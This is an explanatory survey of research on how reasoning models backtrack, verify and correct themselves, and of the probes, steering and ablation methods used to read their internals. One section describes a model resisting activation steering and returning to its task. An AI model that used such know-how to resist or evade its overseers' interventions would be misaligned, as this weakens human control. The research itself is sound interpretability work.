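# How reasoning models backtrack, verify and correct themselves internally

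## What reasoning models do when they reconsider, and how researchers look inside them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its work, called a reasoning trace, before it answers a problem. Partway through a trace, the model often breaks off, writes a word such as "Wait", and goes back over what it has done. It may find a mistake and fix it, or find nothing and carry on. Since early 2025, researchers have tried to work out whether some internal signal registers an error, which parts of the model do the checking, what produces words like "Wait", and whether a written change of mind accompanies any change in the computation. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, because outsiders can read and alter their internals.

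The company DeepSeek-AI printed a good specimen in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the model of that name. The problem takes positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ that add up to 17, defines Sₙ as the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k − 1)² + aₖ²), and asks for the one n that makes Sₙ an integer. The later part of the trace, abridged and with notes in italics, goes like this:

1. After some calculus the model arrives at Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). *An intermediate result.*
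2. "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps." *A hesitation token, the usual name for a word like "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively" in this position, and the start of a check.*
3. The model goes through the derivation again, point by point. *The check itself.*
4. "Yeah, that seems to check out." *The result stands.*
5. Some factoring gives n = 12. *An answer proposal: a sentence that states a candidate answer and after which the model could stop.*
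6. The model puts 12 back into the formula and gets √21025 = 145, an integer. *Another check, this time with no hesitation token.*
7. It gives 12 as the final answer.

Steps 2 to 4 and step 6 are verification, which means checking whether a step or an answer is right, whatever the result. These checks don't change anything in this stretch of the trace.

A model backtracks when it abandons or reopens a line of work or an answer, and it can do this without checking its work. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace about an ant that walks along the edges of a cube to the opposite corner. The model considers unfolding the cube into a flat net but drops the idea because it might complicate things. It then writes "wait, another approach" and turns to the cube's geometry, without having found an error or tested a result.

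Self-correction means replacing a wrong step or answer with a better one without outside help. It can happen with no stated check and no change of plan, as in the made-up line "17 × 6 = 92, or rather 102". In real traces it usually occurs alongside the other behaviours. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for labelling each step of a trace by its function, includes an example from chemistry. The model puts the weight of an ethoxy group (OCH₂CH₃) at 31, writes "Wait", recalculates and gets 16 + 29 = 45. This verification leads to a self-correction without a change of method.

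Published definitions of verification and backtracking differ. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instructs its classifier to count only the checking step as verification and the pivot after a failed check as backtracking. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) defines backtracking more loosely, as going back to an earlier stage either to explore an alternative or to correct a mistake. The repaired ethoxy weight would count as backtracking under the looser definition but probably not under the stricter one. Two papers can therefore correctly report different backtracking rates for the same model.

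### Two ways to make a reasoning model

Every reasoning model starts from a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers turn the base model into a reasoning model in two main ways, which they often combine.

One route is reinforcement learning on correct answers. DeepSeek-AI used an algorithm called GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and assigns a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then works out how far each answer stands above or below its group:

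Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. The only reward based on the trace is a second one for putting the reasoning inside the right tags, so the model gets no direct reward for writing "Wait". If the habit helps, it becomes more common because answers that contain it score better.

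Training can also make traces longer without improving the reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base using only reinforcement learning. During this training, its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-R1, the better-known model, was trained in four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand example traces, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning on examples, and more reinforcement learning. Below, "RL-trained" means that the model itself was trained with rewards for correct answers, whether or not it also learned from examples.

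The other route is distillation. An existing reasoning model writes many traces, and a smaller model learns to predict them token by token, just as it learned to predict ordinary text. DeepSeek-AI made the six R1-Distill models this way, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 samples made with DeepSeek-R1. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* report, **the R1-Distill models received only supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning.**

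A large share of the experiments on backtracking use R1-Distill models. When one of these models writes "Wait", it reproduces a pattern from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and no reward ever depended on whether the word helped the smaller model. Researchers use these models because they are small, open and perform well. DeepSeek-AI tried more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-32B and reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the distilled model built on the same base.

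A few other models come up often. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through 120 model checkpoints on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Their counts give a first idea of how much these models differ.

| Model | Started from | Training | "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1 traces | 3.25 |
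| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Listed among models fine-tuned on traces | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | Its own base | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 3.93 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | Olmo 3 7B | Fine-tuning, preference tuning, reinforcement learning | 4.52 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning only | below 0.01 |

(The label on QwQ does not rule out later reinforcement learning; Kou and colleagues list Qwen3 in the same group.) Open-Reasoner-Zero is the exception. Training raised its accuracy on these problems from 10.8% to 91.4%, although the base model's score is low partly because of the prompt format. The trained model wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens of output, so it solves these problems almost without using the word.

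### The "aha moment"

Interest in this behavior began with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Partway through training, the model was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started the problem again. DeepSeek-AI presented the episode as evidence that reinforcement learning alone can produce reflection. Three experts listed ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

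Given the timing of that spike, some of the extra "Wait"s may have appeared simply because the model had room for longer answers. At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the *DeepSeek-R1* report notes that answers became much longer at that point.

Within weeks, other groups asked whether reinforcement learning had created the behaviour or only encouraged it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical training, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

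To explain the gap, they looked for four behaviours in the outputs:

- verification, as in "Let's verify this result by..."
- backtracking, as in "This approach won't work because..."
- subgoal setting, which breaks a problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, which works from the desired result back to the inputs

Qwen showed all four behaviours before reinforcement learning, at much higher rates than Llama. Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on examples that contained backtracking and other behaviours before applying reinforcement learning, and it improved about as much as Qwen. The examples worked just as well when they showed the right behaviours but reached wrong answers. Fine-tuning on examples padded to the same length with placeholder tokens did not work as well, so the benefit did not come from length alone. Many later studies used the same four categories.

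Liu and colleagues then gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, and found that it already produced a fair number of self-reflections, including "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." in a problem on Pascal's triangle. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), which Kou and colleagues cite alongside this result, also reports reflection before any reinforcement learning.

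The two groups measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict DeepSeek-AI's finding that "wait" was nearly absent early on.

 

<!-- Correction: the sentence just above should read only "The two groups measured different things." -->

Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their keyword list because it produced too many false positives. They searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and counted a question as showing reflection if any of eight responses contained it. A base model can occasionally reflect using other phrases, and reinforcement learning can still make "wait" common. This evidence suggests that the training amplified a behaviour the base model already had.

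### Reading and changing a model's internals

All of these models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine each token's probability of coming next. The numbers at any of these stages are called the model's activations.

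A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether the step just written is correct. If the probe works on new traces, the activations contain information that predicts that property, but the model may not use it. The probe may even be detecting something correlated with correctness, such as how easy the problem is, instead of correctness itself.

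Many properties seem to correspond to a direction in the space of activations, and the usual way to find one is the **difference of means**. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, write it as

u = (1/|D₊|) Σ a(p) − (1/|D₋|) Σ a(p)

where the first sum runs over D₊, a set of examples that show the behaviour, the second over D₋, a set for comparison, and a(p) is the activation on example p. For backtracking, D₊ held the traces with passages that GPT-4o had labelled as backtracking, and D₋ was the whole dataset. The method is cheap, but u picks up every average difference between the two sets, including ones nobody intended.

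**Steering** tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of the direction u to the residual stream while the model runs, replacing the activation a with a + αu. If the model then backtracks more, the direction can cause backtracking, which a probe cannot show. But adding a large multiple may produce activations that never occur naturally, and adding an unrelated vector may have some of the same effect. Ward and colleagues found that even random noise made R1-Distill-Llama-8B write "Wait" more often, though their backtracking direction had a much larger effect. The same direction predicted backtracking poorly when used as a probe, because it was active in many places where no backtracking followed.

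In **ablation**, researchers disable an attention head, an MLP or a direction and observe which abilities the model loses. If the model can no longer check its answers, checking depended on that part, though a large enough ablation impairs checking along with everything else. If nothing changes, the part may still matter, because another part may have compensated for its loss. **Activation patching** is less disruptive. Researchers replace an activation with one from a matched run that differs only in the respect under study, then measure the change in output. This shows where that difference matters, but only for the contrast the researchers built.

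The **logit lens** applies the unembedding matrix to an activation or a direction from a middle layer to show which tokens it directly promotes. This can identify directions that merely promote a particular word, but it misses any effect that works through later layers. Ward and colleagues' direction barely promotes "wait" or "but" under the logit lens, yet it still causes backtracking.

A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary:

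a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with most of the f's equal to zero

The directions dᵢ are called features, and researchers name each one by reading the passages where it is most active. The method can find features that nobody thought to look for. But its reconstructions are imperfect, and the names are human guesses. A feature that is active on "Wait" may represent the word rather than doubt, so researchers have to steer or ablate the feature to find out what it does.

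### Counting backtracking

Most of these experiments need a number for how much a model backtracks, and there are two common ways to get one.

The simplest way to detect reconsideration in a reasoning trace is to count certain words. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that phrases with "wait" or "alternatively" often signal reconsideration, and Ward and colleagues measure backtracking as the share of words in a trace that are "wait" or "hmm". The other way is to have a language model read the trace and label it, as Venhoff and colleagues did with GPT-4o and Gandhi and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini.

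Studies also measure these behaviours in different units. Venhoff and colleagues report the fraction of sentences that show a behaviour. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts each behaviour at most once per response, so a trace that backtracks ten times scores the same as one that backtracks once.

The two methods agree only moderately. Ward and colleagues compared their keyword with GPT-4o's labels on unsteered traces. GPT-4o labelled about 63% of the sentences picked out by the keyword as backtracking, and the keyword found about 65% of all the sentences GPT-4o gave that label. Under strong steering, the 63% fell to about 48%, which is a problem because people most want to use the keyword in steering experiments. The researchers also judged sentences themselves and accepted about 83% of the keyword's picks. Part of the disagreement arose because GPT-4o had labelled real backtracking as "uncertainty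 estimation".

Keyword search and the judge model both produce false positives. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a response tries one value of k after another, with the instruction to "increase k and check again". A keyword search flags this as reflection, but it is only a loop. In another example, the model looks for a multiple of both 3 and 4 below 500, rejects 496 and moves to 492. The judge model labeled this self-reflection, but Liu and colleagues disagreed. They counted only cases that both methods flagged.

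A poor language-model judge can get even the direction of a trend wrong. Kou and colleagues took 60 sentences from Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and had a panel of experts label them blind. By the experts' labels, the rate of real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language-model judge's labels showed it falling from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge's labels were close to the experts'. The sample is small, but it shows that researchers need to check a judge against human labels before relying on the trends it finds.

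None of these counts measures how often a model corrects itself, and the count of "Wait" is an especially poor measure. The DeepSeek-R1 trace at the start of this section contains three "Wait"s from the formula for Sₙ onwards, and none of them introduces a correction. One opens a check that confirms the formula, one introduces the remark that 17² is 289, and one introduces a routine factoring. Kou and colleagues tested this by giving a model partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error. The final checkpoint of Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning-only version wrote "wait" within the next two sentences after 73.7% of the solutions with an error and 25.4% of those without one.

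The count also misses things. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, another model fine-tuned on traces, rarely writes "wait" but starts sentences with "but" extremely often. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of R1-style training in which the model learned elaborate self-correction without writing phrases like "Wait, wait". Late in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until one worked. A count of written checks would have shown a decline in verification even though the model was still searching.

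To count corrections properly, researchers have to follow what happens to each claim. Lee and colleagues separately label the start of a check, a switch to another plan, and a step that contradicts or corrects an earlier one. In reasoning models, they found an average of 19.1 checks of intermediate steps per trace, against 6.1 checks of the final answer, so a study that covers only what follows the first answer misses most of the checking. Human annotators agreed closely on these labels. The links between steps distinguish a correction from a check that changes nothing, but the best language model did less well at finding and naming them, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.646.

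## Internal signals that an answer or a step is wrong

Suppose a model writes "17 × 6 = 92" in the middle of a trace. An error signal is any quantity in the model's activations that tends to differ between mistakes like this one and correct steps. Finding one shows that the activations contain information about the mistake, but not that the model uses this information or that the signal triggers corrections. The claim about corrections is stronger, because a model could use the information only to become less certain of its final answer. Only experiments that change the signal can test these two claims.

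### Reading whether an answer is right

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to tell whether an answer a model had just reached was correct. They used five R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of logic puzzles. They split each trace wherever a paragraph contained a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then identified any answer proposed in each piece and compared it with the known solution. The probe took the last-layer activations at the piece's final token and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. It was a very small neural network, and in many cases the best version was a weighted sum of the activations.

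The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B passed 0.9 on AIME, though that test had only 104 answers from 25 problems.

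The probes were also fairly well calibrated, so that answers with an estimate of 80% were right about 80% of the time. The standard measure sorts answers into groups with similar estimates and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share of right answers in group b − average estimate in group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The error was 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and 0.14 at worst.

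Plain accuracy makes these probes look better than they are. The MATH probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B was right about 80% of the time, but about 77% of that model's answers in the training data were correct, so always guessing "correct" would do nearly as well. The probes also transferred unevenly between datasets. One trained on MATH worked as well on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, as one trained on GSM8K itself, but the GSM8K probe scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, where one would expect a general signal of error to do better.

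Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained on long reasoning traces, and this probe did much worse. They suggest that training on such traces strengthens the signal. But the instruct model gives one answer per problem, compared with about six for the reasoning model, so its probe probably had far fewer examples to learn from.

They then used the probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B early, taking an answer as final as soon as the probe's estimate for it passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the traces were 19% shorter. With 0.85, accuracy was 88.2% and the traces were 24% shorter. For a similar number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% when using the probe.

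Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the models encode correctness but fail to make full use of it. The experiment shows that the model often continues when its activations already predict a right answer. It doesn't show whether the model uses the information at all, because nobody altered the signal.

### Error or difficulty?

A simpler explanation for much of this is that the probes detect how hard a problem is. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy problems right and 20% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A probe that could only tell easy problems from hard ones would reach an AUROC of 0.88 on this model's answers, even though it would contain no information about any particular mistake.

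Zhang and colleagues did not control for difficulty, so their probe may have detected how hard a problem was rather than whether the answer was correct. The probe could predict correctness, though less accurately, after only a tenth of the paragraphs leading up to an answer, as a difficulty probe would. The early-stopping result doesn't rule this out, because a difficulty probe would also stop early on easy problems and let the model continue on hard ones.

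One control is to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this in part. The study probed eight ordinary language models, prompted to solve problems step by step, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On Qwen2.5-3B, a probe at the end of the trace predicted a wrong final answer with an AUROC of 0.95, and one at the end of the first step reached 0.79. A classifier given only the words of the first step reached 0.59. Because the model's stated confidence was also nearly the same for wrong and right answers, Yuan and colleagues concluded that the model detects its errors internally while its text conceals them.

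The text classifier is weak support for that conclusion.

 

The classifier received only the first step, whereas the activations came from a model that had also processed the question. The gap between 0.59 and 0.79 could therefore reflect the difficulty of the question. In one sample of 89 traces, the probe did almost as well after the first step (0.79) as after the whole trace (0.80). A mistake in the fourth step can't have affected the activations at the first, so the early probe must be predicting failure from something else.

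To compare right and wrong traces within the same problem, Yuan and colleagues generated five traces for each of 50 problems. In three of the four ordinary models they list, wrong traces got higher error scores than right traces for the same problem, by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-14B, the difference was only 0.13. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, right traces got slightly higher error scores than wrong ones, but only 14 problems had both kinds of trace, so this result is weak evidence about reasoning models.

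Another of their experiments also tests the probe within problems, by having it choose one of 12 traces generated for each problem. For Qwen2.5-3B this gave 62% accuracy, against 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For Qwen2.5-7B the probe did no better than chance. Since the probe scores 0.95 across problems but can barely choose between attempts at the same one, it probably detects mainly how difficult a problem is.

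*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reviews probes that predict the outcome of reasoning and finds that most lack a control for problem difficulty. Other researchers have decoded difficulty directly from activations. The paper adds that Yuan and colleagues compared traces of the same problem only for their full-trace probe, so their first-step result lacks this control.

Even comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem can mislead, because they may differ in style. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a model that runs the same layers several times for each token. A probe read the first 48 tokens of two answers to the same question and picked the correct one in 71% of 237 pairs. A simple classifier based on word frequencies picked it in 76%. In most pairs the correct answer stated its conclusion later than the wrong one, and the probe's signal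 tracked this timing.

### Finding where a trace goes wrong

To repair a mistake, a model must first roughly locate it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter et al., 2026) tested whether probes can locate mistakes. The study used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in thinking mode, and collected 144,000 traces from each model on about 36,000 hard mathematics problems.

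To label the wrong traces, they restarted the model from many points in each trace, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. Let V_t be the chance of success from the end of step t. The best chance still ahead in the trace is

V*_t = the largest V_s for any step s from t onwards

and the trace counts as lost from the first step at which V*_t is 0.1 or less. This gives three kinds of failure:

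- In a capability gap, the trace is lost before the model writes anything.
- In a mid-trace failure, it becomes lost at some later step.
- In a near miss, it is never lost, but this attempt ended in a wrong answer anyway.

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model verifies or backtracks, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's advantage was statistically clear but smaller than the minimum of 0.05 set in advance. Controlling for trace length, difficulty and three other variables lowered the probe's AUROC to about 0.73 and 0.72. Some information about correctness therefore remains after these controls, but much less than the original score suggests.

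The probe also missed most wrong answers. The table shows the share of wrong traces that the probe scored as at least 50% likely to be right.

| Kind of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Mid-trace failure | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

This is compatible with good calibration, because about five in six of the larger model's traces were right and a calibrated probe starts from a high estimate. The probe did worst on the traces from which the model could not recover. It may respond to how settled the model is on an answer, even a wrong one. But the pattern also depends on how researchers train the probe. Another probe on the same activations, trained partly on the measured chances of success, scored mid-trace failures lower than near misses, whereas the first probe had scored them higher.

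Subhnil and colleagues found that their probes were mostly no better at locating the failing step than a rule that always guesses a point a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. On the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the right place in 46.9% of mid-trace failures. A probe trained for this task reached 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes gave a gain of 2.6 percentage points under one training setting and no clear gain under the other. On the 8B model, the only probe tested scored 42.9%, against 50.3% for the rule.

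Two flaws weaken this negative result. An indexing error made the probes read activations from earlier in the trace than intended, and for about half the traces the reading for the final step came from a previous step. Nobody has rerun the tests with the correct positions. The researchers think the bigger problem is noise in the labels, which are based on 4 to 16 restarts per point.

A trace does not always become lost at its first mistake, because the model may still catch that mistake. Studies that plant errors avoid this complication. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected corrupted reasoning steps with an AUROC above 0.91, even for types of error missing from their training data. Holding out whole problems changed the scores by at most 0.003, so the probes had not simply memorized problems. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*,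 Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues use probes to check individual steps with little compute.

Planted errors are probably easier to detect than natural ones. A number changed by hand clashes with the text around it, whereas a model's own mistake often follows smoothly from what it wrote before. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* cites work in which probes on corrupted text tracked coherence rather than correctness. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* does not claim that the models use the signal.

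### Changing the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried to use their error signal to improve the reasoning of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took the probe's direction w, scaled to length 1, and subtracted it from each activation h as the model wrote:

h′ = h − α(h · w)w

Setting α = 1 removes the direction completely, and larger values reverse it. Accuracy rose by at most four percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy by six. Asking the model to retry its answers lowered accuracy by three points. Replacing the 3B model's activations with an equal mix of the originals and those from a correct trace reduced its accuracy from 65% to zero.

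Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", but the evidence is less clear than that. Blending activations from two different texts may break the model whether or not it uses an error signal. In one test on a small set of problems that the 7B model solved only some of the time, subtracting the direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. They also write that reinforcement learning doesn't change their findings, but the only reasoning model they tested was distilled, and they report no interventions on it.

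Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, reached a similar result in a much smaller setting. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on a version of the Countdown number game with explicit search and backtracking. They looked for correctness directions using probes, differences of means and direct optimization. The directions carried information about whether the reasoning was on track, but steering with them did not consistently improve it.

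A signal that doesn't improve accuracy could still make a model stop and check its work, even if the check doesn't succeed. An informal experiment on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B tested this more directly by measuring whether the model starts to correct itself.

The experimenter cut traces on MATH problems about halfway through, at the end of a sentence or line, and made a copy of each with its last number changed. The experimenter then measured how much more strongly the model favoured words such as "Wait", "But" and "Actually" as the next token after the corrupted copy than after the original, and kept the 21,000 pairs, out of about 49,000, with a large difference. Activation patching showed that most of this difference was already present at layer 20. Subtracting the mean activations of the clean and corrupted copies at that layer gave a single direction, and patching only the component along it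 recovered most of the effect.

Holding the direction at a high value made the model correct itself when there was no mistake. When the direction was held at a low value, the model carried on past real mistakes rather than opening the correction with a different word. The intervention also worked outside mathematics, on a false statement about the capital of France. Most of the direction's effect on the next word passed through later layers, so the direction does more than promote "Wait" directly.

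The direction was already more active at the altered number, before the model could respond. In the model's own unaltered traces, the strongest activation the experimenter found was at a clear error that the model never corrected. This suggests that the direction activates at some errors even when the model doesn't correct them.

Each pair shares the same problem and nearly all of the same text, so difficulty and writing style can't explain the difference, though incoherence still can. The experimenter also kept only pairs in which the model already leaned towards a correction, which favours a direction tied to correcting over one tied to errors in general. There are no figures for how often the direction misses errors or responds to correct steps, and no comparison with random directions, even though random noise alone had some effect in Ward and colleagues' experiment. Still, this is the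 best evidence here that changing an error signal changes whether a model corrects itself, at least for planted errors in one distilled model.

### Recovering from steering

Something similar happens in a model without reasoning training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B everyday questions, such as how to organize a closet, while steering it towards an unrelated topic by boosting one sparse autoencoder feature at every token. In one case, they asked about probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability while the steering was still on.

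The model started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, or 3.8% of the total. Four smaller models started again and improved in less than 1% of their steered responses. Without steering, no model started again in any of 7,892 responses.

McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in the restarts by comparing normal question-answer pairs with shuffled pairs, in which each answer belonged to a different question. They found 26. Switching all of them off reduced the share of responses with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a fall of 25%, and hardly changed the quality of first attempts. Switching off random features with similar levels of activity raised the share slightly, to 7.9%. The reduction is therefore specific to the chosen features, but three-quarters of the restarts still occur without them.

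About half of the 26 features are no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, and their automatic labels range from "Hesitation and uncertainty markers" to document formatting, so the set isn't simply an off-topic detector. Switching off either the features that are more active on mismatched answers or the remaining ones reduced recoveries. In a small test on 20 new questions, switching off all 26 lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of about three responses.

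The features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages that led to a restart as in ordinary responses. But the ordinary responses stayed on topic, so this comparison can't show whether the features signal a coming correction or only respond to off-topic text.

McKenzie and colleagues tested that second possibility by giving the off-topic text to the same model without steering, as if the model had written it. The model started again 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, depending on the length of the text, compared with 2% to 3% for steered runs on the same questions. About 95% of its restarts led to a better answer, compared with about half under steering. Reading the text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the restarts can be explained without assuming that the model detects the steering in its activations.

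The model's behavior after the restart is harder to explain, because once it has written a few relevant sentences, they may be enough to keep it on topic. The researchers took 447 successful recoveries and scored how relevant the text was under continued steering. The score was 8.7 with no relevant text to build on, and 30.4 after a relevant passage as long as the model's own corrected text. The model's own text after the restart scored 54.5. Recent relevant text accounts for 21.8 of the 45.8 points gained, or a little under half.

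The rest could come from internal resistance to the steering, or from the wording of the correction, which may guide the model better than a generic passage. Selection probably contributes too, because the 447 cases included only those where the recovery had worked, while the comparison passages were not filtered for success.

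## How a small model trained by reinforcement learning checks its own answers

A probe can find information about correctness in a model's activations without showing how the model decides whether its answer is correct. To trace that decision, Lee, Sun and colleagues trained a small model whose checks all take the same form (*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, 2025). They found attention heads that link the number the model has just computed to the target number in the question. Switching off three of these heads made the model reject correct solutions and keep searching.

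### A model that marks every attempt

The task is Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues also used. In one example, the model has to combine 20, 14 and 40 to make 28.

Lee and colleagues started from the base model Qwen2.5-3B and followed the recipe of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so theirs is an RL-trained model that never learned from another model's traces. The two rewards were the same as in that recipe, one for a correct final answer and one for using the right tags. Neither reward depended on checking, yet the trained model marks every attempt:

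| Attempt | Result the model wrote | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | this works |

In the first row, the model took 40 − 14 to be 10, but the right result is 6. The mark is still correct, because neither number is 28. The model checks here whether the number it wrote equals the target, so an arithmetic mistake that happened to produce 28 would presumably pass.

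Reinforcement learning often makes a model's outputs less varied, an effect called mode collapse. Developers usually want to avoid this, but it made the model's verdicts easier for Lee and colleagues to collect. Every trace has the same form, so the verdict always appears in the same place, as the word "this" or "not" after an opening bracket. They could collect hundreds of thousands of verdicts automatically. Backtracking is hard to count in ordinary traces because researchers have to rely on keyword searches and language-model judges to find it.

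### From the target number to the verdict

The target number is in the prompt, so the model could check a result by comparing it with the target. Only attention heads can bring the target to the current position, so Lee and colleagues looked for heads that put at least 10% of their attention on it when the model had just written a correct result. They call these previous-token heads because they attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. The paper gives their number as 25 in one passage and 33 in the ablations, out of 576 heads in the model. The larger figure fits better, since the appendix lists 29 different heads. Nearly all are in layers 1 to 22 of the model's 36.

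The next part of the mechanism is in the MLPs. In Qwen2.5-3B, each MLP contains 11,008 neurons, and neuron j computes a single number from the residual stream x:

m_j = SiLU(g_j · x) × (u_j · x)

Here g_j and u_j are two fixed vectors that determine what the neuron responds to, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds m_j v_j to the residual stream, where v_j is a third fixed vector. The MLP's output is the sum of these contributions from all its neurons.

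To find the neurons that matter for checking, Lee and colleagues first trained a probe at each layer on 327,680 examples. Each probe used the activations just before the model wrote "this" or "not" to predict whether the attempt had succeeded. Accuracy usually stayed above 90% after the first few layers. Problem difficulty could explain the results of many probes in the previous section, but not of these, because a single trace contains both rejected attempts and an accepted one.

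The probe supplies one direction for success and one for failure. In each layer, Lee and colleagues picked the 50 vectors v_j most similar to the success direction ("valid vectors") and the 50 most similar to the failure direction ("invalid vectors"). The logit lens shows which words these vectors promote. A valid vector in layer 29 promotes "yes" and "exactly", and one in layer 30 promotes "correctly". An invalid vector in layer 26 promotes Chinese words for "failed" and "not enough". The most readable vectors are in the second half of the model.

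The same method shows the verdict forming across layers. Averaged over 300 correct attempts, the top word at layer 28 is "SUCCESS", with a probability of 0.34. By layer 31 it is "yes", and at layer 36 it is "this", with a probability of 0.98. After failed attempts, the top word at layer 28 is Chinese for "does not conform". The paper reports, but does not explain, that successes often go with English words and failures with Chinese ones.

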